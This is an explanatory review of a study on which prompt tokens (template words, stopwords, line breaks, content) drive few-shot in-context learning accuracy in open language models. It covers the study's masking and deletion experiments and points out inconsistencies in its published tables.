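# Template and Stopword Tokens in In-Context Learning

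## What is the claim, and how was it tested?

When a large language model answers a new case using a few worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy depends more on the internal vectors it computed at the examples' fixed wording, punctuation and line breaks than on those at their informative words. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this mostly for text classification, with openly available models from 2023 that have 3 to 33 billion parameters. An earlier version of the study, *Identifying and Analyzing Task-Encoding Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024), called the performance-critical tokens "task-encoding" and made a larger claim about them.

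The result differs from how people read. Bai and colleagues cite eye-movement research in which readers' eyes rest on content words about 85 percent of the time. A person learning to sort news from a few sorted articles would look at the articles, because the word "Answer:" is the same in every example and gives no information about any of them.

### How a word can hold what came before it

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or newline characters. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of layers. Models of this size have a few dozen layers. The vectors at a token's position make up that token's representation.

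Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions. At every position, the model computes a weight for each position it can access, takes a weighted mix of the vectors there, and adds the mix to the current position's vector. The models in this study are decoder-only transformers, in which a position can access only itself and earlier positions, so information moves only from left to right. In the usual shorthand, one position "reads" another when attention carries information from the second to the first.

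When the word "Answer:" follows a news article, its vectors before the first layer are the same whether the article is about baseball or satellite radio. After one layer, they include a mix of vectors from the article. Each further layer adds more, drawing on positions that have also been mixing in vectors from the positions before them. The word's representation can therefore differ a great deal between examples, even though the word stays the same. The architecture permits this, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses it.

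In-context learning means doing a task from examples given in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) made the technique widely known. Each worked example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and its label, and the new case at the end of the prompt is called the test example. Because the weights stay fixed, any information from the demonstrations has to reach the test example through attention. Experimenters can therefore block part of that attention to see what it contributes.

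The study also had a practical motive. Reordering the same demonstrations can change the accuracy of in-context learning considerably, and nobody can say exactly why. Earlier research on the mechanism had mostly looked at the labels or the last token of the prompt. Bai and colleagues set out to cover all the tokens in between.

### Sorting the tokens of a prompt

The running example comes from AGNews, a dataset of short news items in four categories. The prompt opens with an instruction: "Classify the news articles into the categories of World, Sports, Business, and Technology." Each demonstration that follows consists of "Article:", the text of a news item, a line break, "Answer:", the label, and two line breaks. An item about a radio executive joining the company Sirius is labeled "Business", and one about the New York Yankees is labeled "Sports". The test example follows the same pattern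 but stops after "Answer:", and the model has to supply the next word.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the sorting with a demonstration about Richard Branson's plan for commercial space flights. Its label is "Technology".

| Group | What belongs to it | In the Branson demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | The fixed wording around inputs and labels | "Article:", "Answer:", line breaks |
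| Stopword tokens | Punctuation and function words from a short list | "the" (three times), "of", "into", a comma, two full stops, line breaks |
| Content tokens | Everything else in the input | "moon", "Branson", "astronauts", but also "to", "a", "on", "for" |
| Label tokens | The answer | "Technology" |

In the last column, "to", "a" and "on" count as content, though most stopword lists would include them, because the main list used here holds only words and marks that also occur in the task's instruction. For AGNews, that leaves "the", "into", "of", "and", the comma, the full stop and the line break. The list changes with the dataset, so "on" is a content token in a news item but a stopword token in TREC, a dataset of questions, because TREC's instruction contains it. Bai and colleagues kept the list short because they assumed that a model would store task-relevant information densely,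 in few tokens. They also repeated the masking experiments with a standard list from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit, and drew the same conclusions.

Line breaks are the other oddity, because they are both part of the template and on the stopword list. Any experiment that hides one group and shows the other needs a rule for them. The 2024 text keeps line breaks readable as long as either group is readable, whereas Bai and colleagues' 2026 text hides them as soon as either group is hidden. The choice of rule has a large effect on some of the accuracy figures.

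### Masking and deletion

The main method is attention masking, called "representation-level ablation" in the paper (an ablation removes part of a system to find out what the part did). The model first processes the instruction and all the demonstrations normally, so the representations of "Answer:" and "Technology" can include any information from the Branson item. The masking begins only when the model processes the test example. The test example's tokens can still attend to one another, but within the demonstrations they can attend only to the groups of tokens that the experimenters chose.

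If the experimenters hide the content tokens, the model processes the test example with direct access to only "Article:", eight scattered stopword tokens, the line breaks, "Answer:" and "Technology" from the Branson demonstration. But it has already processed the hidden words about the moon, the astronauts and Branson, so the representations of the visible tokens may still contain information about them.

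Showing or hiding each of the three groups gives eight settings, from ordinary in-context learning, where everything is readable, to a zero-shot baseline. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy in all eight. In the main tests, every masked setting keeps the instruction and the label tokens readable, because earlier research had found the instruction essential for performance and Wang and colleagues had shown in 2023 that label tokens matter a great deal.

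Because the labels stay readable, gains over the zero-shot baseline may be hard to interpret. "Zero-shot" normally means a prompt with no demonstrations, and therefore no demonstration labels. If Bai and colleagues use the term that way, a setting that adds one token group to the baseline also adds the labels, which may account for some of the gain. Comparing one token group with another is safer because the labels are readable in both settings.

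The second method, text deletion (the paper's "token-level ablation"), removes the chosen tokens from the prompt before the model processes it. Without its content tokens, the Branson item is a string of "the", "of", "into" and punctuation, followed by the label "Technology", so no representation in the prompt can carry its information about space flight. Masking tests whether the test example needs direct access to a group of tokens, while deletion tests whether those tokens matter at all, including indirectly through the representations of later tokens. If accuracy holds when content tokens are masked but falls when they are deleted, the natural explanation is that their information reaches the test example through those later tokens.

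Deletion differed slightly across the groups. Bai and colleagues deleted template tokens from the test example as well as the demonstrations, to keep the two consistent. This removed the final "Answer:" from the test example, which is a more drastic intervention than hiding the template tokens of the demonstrations. A supplementary experiment deleted the template from the demonstrations only.

### What "performance-critical" means

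Bai and colleagues give their central term a formal definition. Let H be the set of representations of all tokens in the prompt before the test example, divided into groups, and let G be one of these groups. Write Acc(S) for the accuracy of a given model on a given dataset when the test example may read only the representations in S. The group G is performance-critical if both of these hold:

- Acc(G) ≫ Acc(∅): accuracy with only this group readable is far above accuracy with nothing readable.
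- Acc(H) ≫ Acc(H without G): accuracy with everything readable is far above accuracy with everything except this group.

The first condition tests whether the group is useful by itself, and the second tests whether the model can do without it. A group can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a model scores 40 percent with nothing readable, 70 percent with only G readable, 80 percent with everything readable, and 78 percent with everything except G. G is useful by itself, but it fails the second condition because the other groups can stand in for it. A group can also fail the first condition and meet the second, if it does nothing alone but the others depend on it.

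The definition sets no threshold for "far above" and refers only to a "noticeable" improvement and a "noticeable" degradation. The paper instead compares the groups and concludes that some are more prone to be performance-critical than others. Most of the differences between settings are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which means they are probably real but not necessarily large. The experiments also do not quite match the formula. Each token should belong to exactly one group, but line breaks do not, and the instruction and the labels are readable even when the formula would leave nothing readable.

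One could in principle apply the definition to each token separately, but Bai and colleagues rule this out as computationally intractable. Running one masked setting on DBPedia's full test set of 70,000 cases took them 42 hours with their smallest model, and a prompt with several demonstrations contains many tokens. The tokens also change whenever the demonstrations do. "Karmazin", the name of the radio executive, appears in one news item and perhaps never again, whereas "Answer:" is in every prompt. Grouping tokens makes it possible to average over many prompts.

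Because the test works on groups of tokens, a group can pass when only some of its tokens matter, or fail even though it contains a few important ones. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the tokens by hand and that the identification "lacks precision". They suspect one such case in chat-tuned versions of the model Llama 2, where the results for the question dataset TREC departed from the general pattern. They guess that question words such as "who" and "when", which count as content, had become performance-critical during the chat training.

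### Datasets and models

The main tests use six classification datasets. AGNews covers four news topics, and DBPedia covers 14 categories of encyclopedia-style text, such as companies, athletes and plants. SST2 contains reviews to classify as positive or negative, and TREC contains questions to classify by the type of answer they call for. RTE and CB test textual entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset has its own template. For example, SST2 uses "Review:" and "Sentiment:", while AGNews uses "Article:" and "Answer:". The main tables of the 2026 text show only the first four datasets, but the averages in those tables cover all six. Results for RTE and CB are in an appendix.

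For each dataset, Bai and colleagues drew 4 demonstrations at random from the training data, and repeated this with 15 random seeds so that the results would not depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. They tested each setting on 500 cases, or on the whole test set if it was smaller. Because 500 is a modest sample for AGNews and DBPedia, they reran the masking experiments for two models with 5,000 cases from each of those datasets and 1,821 from SST2. No accuracy changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

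The core models are OpenLlama 3B and the 7B, 13B and 33B versions of Llama, Meta's first family of openly available language models (B means bill
ions of parameters). The two largest ran at reduced numerical precision to fit on a single graphics processor. Later versions of the paper added Llama 2, its chat-tuned variants, Mistral 7B and then Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025. The Gemma experiments are more limited than the rest, with 5 random seeds and three datasets. The paper also includes smaller experiments on machine translation and question answering. It tests no model above 33 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish the behavior of much larger models.

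### From "task-encoding" to "performance-critical"

Bai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 20 January 2024. In it, they used the term "task-encoding tokens" for tokens whose representations encode the process of solving a task. This claim is about what the representations contain, but the experiments measured accuracy. Bai and colleagues acknowledged the gap in their 2024 text, explaining that they used the effect on performance as "a practical proxy" because a process of solving a task cannot be extracted directly from the representations.

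The version of 24 February 2025 renamed the tokens "performance-critical" and narrowed the claim to what was measured, an effect on accuracy. The claim is the same in the final text, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Some of the older language remains, as in the statement that incorporating information from content tokens makes the performance-critical ones "better at encoding tasks".

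Accuracy under masking reflects what the model uses when it predicts a label. A representation can also contain task information that the model doesn't use at that point, so the published experiments don't show that template tokens carry most of this information. The content tokens might describe the task well in a form that the model never uses when it processes the test example, and masking them would then change nothing. The instruction also names the task and its categories, and the labels give instances of those categories. The model can read both throughout, so the comparison never measures how much information they carry.

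Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than lost information. The earlier "Answer:" tokens mark where a label comes next, so a model without access to them may fail to follow the format even if it can still do the task. This seems likely for Llama 2 7B, which scored 0.9 percent on AGNews with the template hidden. Random guessing among the four categories would give about 25 percent, so the model had probably stopped naming categories at all.

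## How much does accuracy depend on each kind of token?

A model that can read only the demonstrations' template tokens scores 39.8 percentage points above the zero-shot baseline, while one that can read only the content tokens scores 10.7 points above it. Bai and colleagues averaged these gains over the six datasets and the four core models. Masking one group of tokens at a time in the full prompt gives the same ranking.

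| Group | Average gain when it is the only group readable (range over models) | Loss when it alone is masked (range over models) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 10.7 (−6.7 to 19.0) | −0.2 to 2.0 |
| Stopword | 29.7 (17.7 to 36.4) | 2.4 to 9.9 |
| Template | 39.8 (24.6 to 51.7) | 23.8 to 37.6 |

Llama 7B on AGNews is a typical case. Its accuracy is 82.4 percent with nothing masked, 77.9 with the content masked, 78.5 with the stopwords masked and 20.8, which is below chance, with the template masked. When only one kind of token is readable, the model scores 70.8 percent with the template, 57.3 with the stopwords and 32.4 with the content.

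On these figures, template tokens meet both conditions for being performance-critical. Content tokens fail the second, because the models do almost as well without access to them. Stopwords are in between.

The gains are hard to interpret because the zero-shot scores are often far below chance. Llama 13B scores 0.0 percent on RTE, which has only two possible labels, so it can't have been choosing between them. For such a model, part of any gain comes from starting to answer with one of the permitted words. This may account for much of the content tokens' gain. With only the demonstrations' content and labels readable, the four models score between 52.1 and 61.7 percent on the two-way dataset SST2 and between 24.4 and 32.4 percent on AGNews, not far from guessing. Llama 33B even drops on AGNews, from 70.2 percent with no demonstrations to 24.4 percent. It could mostly do the task from the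 instruction, and the masked demonstrations seem to have made it less accurate.

The ranking also has exceptions. OpenLlama 3B does slightly better with only stopwords than with only templates on three of the six datasets. On one of these, TREC, accuracy is lower with the full prompt (21.9 percent) than with no demonstrations (23.6 percent), and masking the content raises accuracy to 27.6 percent. Bai and colleagues suggest that the content was acting as noise.

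### Token counts, other models and other tasks

The number of tokens in each group does not seem to explain the result. If it did, content tokens should have the advantage, because a prompt for the Llama models contains about 221 of them on average, compared with 45 stopword and 53 template tokens. Bai and colleagues also ran a control with equal numbers. They made the labels and 10 randomly chosen tokens from one group readable, and compared the result with 10 tokens drawn from the whole prompt. Mistral 7B scored 58.0 percent with content tokens, 67.6 with the mixed draw, 70.8 with stopwords and 76.3 with template tokens. Llama 2 7B gave the same order, from 43.4 to 57.2 percent. With 40 tokens, content tokens still scored lowest in both models, although stopwords scored slightly higher than template tokens in Llama 2 7B.

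So the number of tokens doesn't explain the ranking, but line breaks might explain some of it. Four AGNews demonstrations contain 12 line breaks, and for Mistral the stopword and template groups have only about 43 and 45 tokens. If those counts include the line breaks, as the definitions imply, a random draw of 10 tokens from either group would include about three line breaks, while a draw of 10 content tokens would include none.

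The ranking also held under three other wordings of the instruction, which Bai and colleagues tested on AGNews and DBPedia with their two smallest models. Each time, templates came first, stopwords second and content last. But the scores varied considerably with the wording. With only the template readable, OpenLlama 3B scored between 51.1 and 67.6 percent on AGNews.

In Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, accuracy is again highest when only the templates are kept, and it falls most when they are masked. The difference between stopwords and content is less consistent. In the published version, Bai and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B loses 3.8 points when the content is masked and 2.5 when the stopwords are masked. The chat-tuned Llama 2 models follow the usual order on average. The 7B version scores 75.6 percent with only templates, 72.9 with only stopwords and 27.9 with only content.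 TREC is the exception, where the 13B chat model does slightly better with only content (67.3) than with only the template (65.6).

Bai and colleagues found the same order in translation from English into French, German and Danish. Llama 7B's French translations score 35.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when only the template is readable. The score is 30.2 with only stopwords and 11.8 with only content. In question answering, the order is the same for all seven models they tested.

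The translation result is weaker evidence than it looks. Bai and colleagues kept the answers readable, as they did in classification, but a translation answer is a whole sentence in the target language, so the model could still read many informative words when the "content" was masked. They also tested only 100 sentences per setting.

The experiments cover only classification, translation and question answering, so many tasks remain untested. The findings may not carry over to prompts without demonstrations. Looking only for tokens that affect accuracy may also miss tokens with some other function.

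### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

Since the zero-shot baseline apparently lacks the demonstration labels, the 39.8 points measure the combined effect of the template and the labels. The two can be separated using a row in the January 2024 version of the paper, in which the test example could read the demonstrations' labels but none of the template's words. Bai and colleagues dropped this row from later tables and never averaged it, but averaging its scores for each dataset gives a gain of about 28 points over zero-shot across the four models. Adding the template's colons raises the gain to about 35 points, and the template's words, such as "Article" and "Answer", supply the remaining 5 or so.

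Adding the words after the colons makes the words look a little less important than they are. In the three Llama models, the labels alone give 26.7 points, the labels and colons give 35.0, and the labels and words without the colons give 35.1. Either addition raises the score by about 8 points, and the two together raise it by about 14. The words and the colons can partly substitute for each other, so whichever is added second looks less important.

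The word just before the label matters more than the one before the input. When the labels and colons stay unmasked, masking the output wording ("Answer" in AGNews) lowers the template-only score by an average of 7.9 points, and masking the input wording ("Article") lowers it by 3.1. These averages are also calculated from the published scores.

Bai and colleagues also ran the opposite test, masking the labels and keeping the template readable. Averaged in the same way, the gain over zero-shot falls to 9.3 points, and the results become erratic. Llama 33B scores 77.3 percent on AGNews, up from 70.2 zero-shot, but only 17.3 on SST2, down from 88.6. Llama 7B and 13B get almost nothing right on DBPedia. Bai and colleagues take the better scores as evidence that template tokens can supply useful information without the labels. This is true on some datasets, but the labels alone raise average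 accuracy about three times as much as the template alone.

The paper doesn't specify whether the model could read line breaks in the labels-only row, where it gains 28 points. In the content-only setting, the model can read the labels and the content but not the line breaks, and it gains only 10.7 points. If the labels-only row also masked the line breaks, then adding the content reduced the gain by about 17 points. That is possible, since irrelevant text can distract a model. A simpler explanation is that the model could read the line breaks in the labels-only row, in which case the 28-point gain came from labels and line breaks together.

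Stopwords contribute little either way. With stopwords, line breaks and labels all readable, the average gain is 29.7 points, only about 2 more than with labels alone.

### Line breaks change the verdict on stopwords

The main experiments treat line breaks unevenly because they belong to both the template and stopword groups. Line breaks are visible to the test example in the template-only and stopword-only settings but not in the content-only setting. When one group is masked from the full prompt, line breaks are masked too if that group is the template or the stopwords, but not if it is the content. In both kinds of experiment, any benefit from line breaks therefore counts toward templates and stopwords, not content.

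Bai and colleagues reran the removal tests with the line breaks left readable. The table's caption describes the line breaks as masked, which contradicts the text, but the scores in the January 2024 version support the text. In this rerun, masking the stopwords lowers accuracy by at most 1.0 point, and OpenLlama 3B gains 0.2. In three of the four models, masking the content lowers accuracy by more than that.

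| Model | Content masked | Stopwords masked, line breaks readable | Template masked, line breaks readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | −0.9 | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| Llama 7B | −2.0 | −0.9 | −12.8 |
| Llama 13B | +0.2 | −0.2 | −17.9 |
| Llama 33B | −1.5 | −1.0 | −9.2 |

(For OpenLlama 3B with the template masked, Bai and colleagues print a loss of 5.4 points, but their scores for the six datasets average out to a loss of 3.5.)

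Stopwords other than line breaks therefore fail the second condition of the definition, by about as much as content tokens do. Accuracy hardly drops when either group is unreadable and everything else is readable. Template tokens still meet the condition in the three Llama models, though the losses are much smaller than in the main table. Llama 33B loses 9.2 points instead of 32.7, and Llama 7B loses 12.8 instead of 37.6. For OpenLlama 3B, whether a loss of 3.5 points is "noticeable" is debatable.

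Several of the paper's robustness checks, including the rerun with larger test samples, also seem to have left line breaks readable. In that rerun, OpenLlama 3B scores 57.3 percent on DBPedia with the template masked, compared with 7.4 percent in the main table and 56.3 percent when line breaks are readable. The smaller and larger samples therefore agree closely in this setting only if one compares the rerun with the line-breaks-readable score. The rerun supports the smaller template effect but doesn't confirm the large one.

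The experiments with the longer NLTK stopword list support the same conclusion. Masking the stopwords on this list hides many more words than before, but it lowers average accuracy by no more than 2.2 points in any of the four models. Masking the template lowers it by 3.5 to 20.0 points.

Another oddity in the main table is that OpenLlama 3B has exactly the same scores on all six datasets whether it can read only the content or both the content and the stopwords. Llama 2 7B and 13B show the same match on all four datasets in the published table. Access to dozens of extra tokens would probably change at least one score by a tenth of a point, so a copied row or a masking error that hid the stopwords in both settings seems more likely. If the stopwords were hidden, the largest losses attributed to removing the template would come from removing both the template and the stopwords.

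Bai and colleagues conclude from the rerun that the line break is a performance-critical token. Its position makes that plausible. In AGNews, one line break directly follows the news item and two follow the label, so attention could have brought information from the whole item, or from the item and its label, into their representations. But line breaks also mark where each part of a demonstration ends, so masking them, like masking "Answer:", may lower accuracy just by obscuring the format.

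### Gemma 3 4B

Gemma 3 4B, the most recent model in the study, fits part of the pattern. Bai and colleagues found that its average accuracy across AGNews, SST2 and DBPedia is 85.6 percent with only the template tokens readable, 80.4 percent with only the stopwords and 18.0 percent with only the content. Its content-only accuracy on AGNews is 1.6 percent, presumably because it, like Llama 2 7B, had stopped answering with category names.

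However, Gemma still scores 81.4 percent when everything except the template is readable. That is only 4.2 points below its template-only score, whereas the gap for Llama 7B in the main table is more than 30 points. The stopwords may be enough for Gemma when the template is missing, or the line breaks may have been readable in this setting, contrary to the rule in the published text. The second explanation is quite likely, because leaving line breaks readable also reduces the accuracy that the earlier models lose without the template. One could check this in the code that Bai and colleagues released as PCT_ICL.

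Gemma's scores with only the template readable also match its scores with only the content masked, to two decimal places on all three datasets. This is suspicious because the stopwords should be readable only in the second setting. Bai and colleagues give no zero-shot or full-prompt score for Gemma. Each condition in their definition of a performance-critical token requires one of those scores, so the Gemma results can rank the three groups but cannot establish that any of them is performance-critical.

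## Does content reach the answer through template tokens, and what makes a template work?

Bai and colleagues conclude that information from the demonstrations' content tokens reaches the answer indirectly, through the representations of template and stopword tokens. When they masked the content tokens after the model had processed them, average accuracy stayed within 2 points of the full prompt's, but accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points when they deleted the same tokens from the text.

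| Model | Full prompt | Content masked | Content deleted | Stopwords deleted | Template deleted from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 44.3 | 58.3 | 17.4 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 72.8 | 54.9 | 74.4 | 29.0 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 70.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 80.9 | 63.0 |

(Average accuracy over the six datasets, in percent.)

### The argument for an indirect route

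Under masking, the model has already processed the content, so later tokens such as "Answer:" can hold information from it, which they can't do under deletion. The gap between the two scores is therefore an estimate of how much the content contributes through other tokens. This gap is 12.8 points for OpenLlama 3B and 17.9, 5.5 and 9.7 points for the three Llama models in order of size.

We cannot tell from the gap which tokens hold the information. The instruction cannot hold it, because it comes before the demonstrations and tokens can attend only to earlier ones. That leaves the template, stopwords, line breaks and labels. The label is an obvious candidate, since it follows the whole input and was never masked. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that labels gather information from the demonstrations. Masking the labels too would not fully settle the question, because "Answer:" in the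 second demonstration can attend to both the content and the label of the first. A more direct test would leave the text intact and stop only the template tokens from attending to the content. If accuracy then fell about as far as it does under deletion, the template would be the main route.

Deletion also reduces each demonstration's input to scattered function words and punctuation, while the test example is still ordinary text. The demonstrations no longer show what an input looks like, and that alone could lower accuracy. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested a similar change by replacing the demonstrations' inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus. Performance dropped by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. The models and the number of demonstrations were different, but losses of that size could account for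 much of the gap between masking and deletion.

The gap also varies across datasets. For Llama 13B, it is 2.6 points on AGNews and 0.6 on DBPedia, but 14.5 on the entailment dataset RTE. The names of news topics may define the task so well that sample articles add little. For Llama 33B, more than half of the average gap comes from CB, which has only 250 test cases.

Stopwords are a weak candidate for the route from content to answer, because deleting them changes average accuracy by less than 1 point in every model. Their representations may well contain information from the preceding content, and Bai and colleagues suggest that models could use them as checkpoints that summarize long texts. But the models do about as well on these tasks without stopwords, so whatever information the stopwords hold must also be available elsewhere.

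### Deleting the template

With the template deleted, every model scored 0 percent on every dataset. This result is less informative than it looks because the deletion also removed the test example's final "Answer:", so the prompt ended with a news item and a line break. Nothing at that point calls for a category name, and the model might just as well write another news item. Bai and colleagues offer a similar explanation and report that accuracy returns to its original level when they restore the template's last token.

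A fairer test deletes the template from the demonstrations and leaves it in the test example. Average accuracy is then between 17.4 and 63.0 percent, which is 19 to 46 points below the full prompt. This is the largest loss from any of the deletions. OpenLlama 3B does slightly worse than with no demonstrations at all, and Llama 7B only 3.4 points better. (These scores are hard to square with the claim that one restored token brings accuracy back, unless Bai and colleagues restored it in the demonstrations too.)

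Even here, the loss comes partly from a mismatch between the demonstrations and the test example. The test example ends in "Answer:", which appears nowhere in the demonstrations, so the prompt never shows a label following it. Llama 13B still scores 82.1 percent on AGNews, compared with 81.6 for the full prompt, but on SST2 its score falls from 94.3 percent to 17.5. Guessing between the two SST2 labels would give about 50 percent, so the model must often have produced something other than either label.

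Bai and colleagues present the template result as confirming Min and colleagues' claim that format matters. The result supports that claim only loosely, because the two groups mean different things by format. Min and colleagues mean the pairing of inputs with labels. They removed it by listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, and found that these prompts performed about the same as prompts without demonstrations, or worse. They did not test removing words like "Answer:". Their default templates were minimal, and longer handwritten ones did not always improve performance.

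The two studies also scored answers differently. Min and colleagues had the model choose the most probable answer from a fixed set of labels, so it could not fall to 0 percent by writing something other than a label, and the prompt did not have to cue it to give one. The zeros in Bai and colleagues' results indicate that their models could write anything. Much of the template's apparent value may therefore come from getting the model to produce a label at all. Scoring Bai and colleagues' prompts with a fixed set of labels would show how much.

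In their best-known experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones and tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets. Performance usually fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. There were exceptions, including a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a set of financial sentences. If the Llama models behave in the same way, they make little use of which input goes with which label. The information that content passes on through other tokens would then mostly be about something else, such as the subject and style of the inputs.

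### Do the words of the template matter?

Bai and colleagues propose that lexical meaning, repetition and structural cues make template tokens critical to performance. They tested each characteristic by disrupting it and measuring the drop in accuracy. The models in these tests all date from 2023, since the newer Gemma 3 4B appears only in the masking experiments.

To test the role of lexical meaning, they changed the template in two ways. One swapped the template's words, so that "Answer:" came before the news item and "Article:" before the label. The other replaced the words with meaningless strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:", keeping the same two strings throughout the prompt. To test the role of repetition, they used new random strings in each demonstration and in the test example. They averaged the results over five sets of strings.

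| Model | Original words | Swapped words | Same random strings | New random strings each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.8 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 63.7 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |

Random strings lower accuracy in all four models, and swapping clearly lowers it in three. Bai and colleagues conclude that lexical meaning matters, especially in larger models. The trend with size depends entirely on OpenLlama 3B, which belongs to a different family. Among the three Llama models, the loss from random strings shrinks with size, from 59.3 points to 21.1 and then 13.4.

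Llama 7B is the outlier, scoring exactly 11.4 percent on SST2 with swapped words, with random strings, and with the template deleted from the demonstrations. It seems to have stopped giving either of the two labels in most cases, though an exact match across three experiments might also be a copying error. After a swap, the prompt ends in "Review:", which is normally followed by a review rather than a label. Template words can therefore lower accuracy by cueing the wrong kind of text, apart from any information their representations hold.

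Random strings are also an extreme way to remove meaning, because they are unlike almost anything in ordinary text. In a supplementary experiment, Bai and colleagues instead tested four templates made of real words on AGNews, DBPedia and TREC. In the first, "dog:" introduces each news item and "cat:" each label. In the second, the pair changes with each example, from "dog" and "cat" to "juice" and "wine", then "sleep" and "wake", and finally "bunny" and "easter" for the test example. The other two use words related to the task. One repeats "article" and "answer", and the other changes between pairs such as "input" and "output".

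| Model | Unrelated words, changing | Unrelated words, repeated | Related words, changing | Related words, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 16.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 | 51.3 |
| Llama 7B | 6.4 | 34.3 | 28.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama 13B | 4.4 | 51.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.5 | 71.5 | 38.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.7 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.3 | 55.4 | 18.1 | 56.3 |

Repeating "dog" and "cat" works about as well as repeating "article" and "answer" in three of the six models, and scores 5 to 9 points lower in the others. In every model, repeating unrelated words works better than using related words that change. Once a template repeats, its meaning seems to matter much less than the results with random strings suggested. Those strings probably hurt performance partly because they were gibberish.

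### Why does repetition help?

Bai and colleagues suggest that without repetition, the necessary information may not accumulate properly in the template's representations. A simpler explanation is that a repeated template gives the model a pattern to continue. The test example ends in "cat:", which has already come before a category name several times in the prompt. With a changing template, the test example ends in "easter:", which has never come before a label. The colon still repeats, but it comes before news items as often as before labels, so it is a poor cue that a label should follow. Accuracy would therefore fall with a changing template even if the template's representations held no information about the task.

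Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, give evidence that models do pick up such patterns. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that Llama 7B assigned to "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found a similar effect in meaningless text, using sequences of random tokens in which two tokens stayed fixed and the rest were replaced at each repetition. After several repetitions, the first fixed token raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if they were apart. The effect grew with model size. Yan and colleagues attribute it to training on ordinary text, where a word becomes more likely to appear again each time it appears.

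They then used Llama 65B and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D, to test which parts of a demonstration keep the model's answers within the permitted labels. Obscuring the text of the questions and options in the demonstrations did not reduce the probability that the model assigned to the four letters. Replacing the option letters and "Answer:" with equivalents reduced it greatly. The repeated parts of the prompt were enough to establish what kind of answer to give.

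This parallels the contrast between template and content tokens, and it doesn't require the template to store anything about the content. But it covers only part of what accuracy measures, because a model can put all its probability on A, B, C and D and still choose the wrong one.

The learned link can also mislead the model. Yan and colleagues rearranged the options so that "D" was the correct answer in all five demonstrations. Accuracy on test questions whose answer was D rose to 77.2 percent, from 52.3 with no demonstrations, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 63.4 to 58.1. A similar bias may have affected the "dog" and "cat" experiment. In Bai and colleagues' printed example, all three demonstrations have the label "Technology". If the prompts they used were often this one-sided, that might help explain why Llama 7B scores only 36.4 percent on AGNews with repeated "article"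 and "answer", compared with 82.4 percent in the main experiment, where the same words were capitalized.

On DBPedia, a meaningful cue can apparently replace a repeated one. Llama 13B scores 76.4 percent when the related words change and 75.6 when they repeat, but 0.0 with changing unrelated words. The test example in the related version ends in "result:", which signals that an answer comes next even if the word hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt, while "easter:" doesn't. A meaningful cue can't replace repetition on TREC, where the same model scores 5.0 percent with changing related words and 23.8 with repeated ones.

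One could separate the two explanations by changing the template in every demonstration but ending the test example with a cue from one of them. The model would then have a pattern to copy, but the template as a whole would still not repeat. If accuracy recovered, that would support the copying explanation. Whichever explanation is right, the practical advice is to keep the template constant, because all six models did better that way.

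### Structural cues

A template also divides a prompt into parts by marking where an input ends and a label begins. To isolate this function, Bai and colleagues used a single demonstration with random strings as its template. They reasoned that the strings would have no meaning and, with only one demonstration, would not repeat. Average accuracy fell from 53.3 to 40.9 percent in OpenLlama 3B, from 64.3 to 10.2 in Llama 7B, from 70.1 to 39.7 in Llama 13B, and from 76.9 to 54.0 in Llama 33B.

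These losses are little evidence about structure, because the random strings stand in the same places as the original words and separate the same parts. Replacing the words mainly removes their meaning. Removing the template altogether again gave 0 percent, but that prompt also lacks a cue to answer. Using a single demonstration doesn't quite rule out repetition either, because the test example presumably uses the same strings.

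In a more relevant experiment with the same prompts, Bai and colleagues used masking to compare a test example that could attend to the random strings, the colons and the label with one that could attend only to the colons and the label. Access to the strings raised average accuracy by 9.3 points in OpenLlama 3B, and by 1.1, 12.8 and 9.7 points in the three Llama models. Bai and colleagues infer that the strings' representations held task information simply because the strings acted as dividers. The model could also get the same gain by matching the final string to its earlier copy, which came just before a label.

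The averages are doubtful because the scores for SST2 and RTE are identical to the decimal in all twelve rows of results with random strings. SST2 contains film reviews and RTE contains pairs of sentences, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other. The remaining datasets mostly show a gain, with exceptions such as TREC, where Llama 7B scores 7.6 percent when it can read the strings and 14.6 percent when it can't.

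## How does the finding fit other accounts of in-context learning?

Like Bai and colleagues, other researchers have found that the test example draws on a few positions in the prompt much more than on the rest. But most of them locate the task information at the demonstrations' labels and at the last token of the prompt. The most direct test of the template tokens in between suggests that, on simple tasks, they matter more for marking the format than for storing information.

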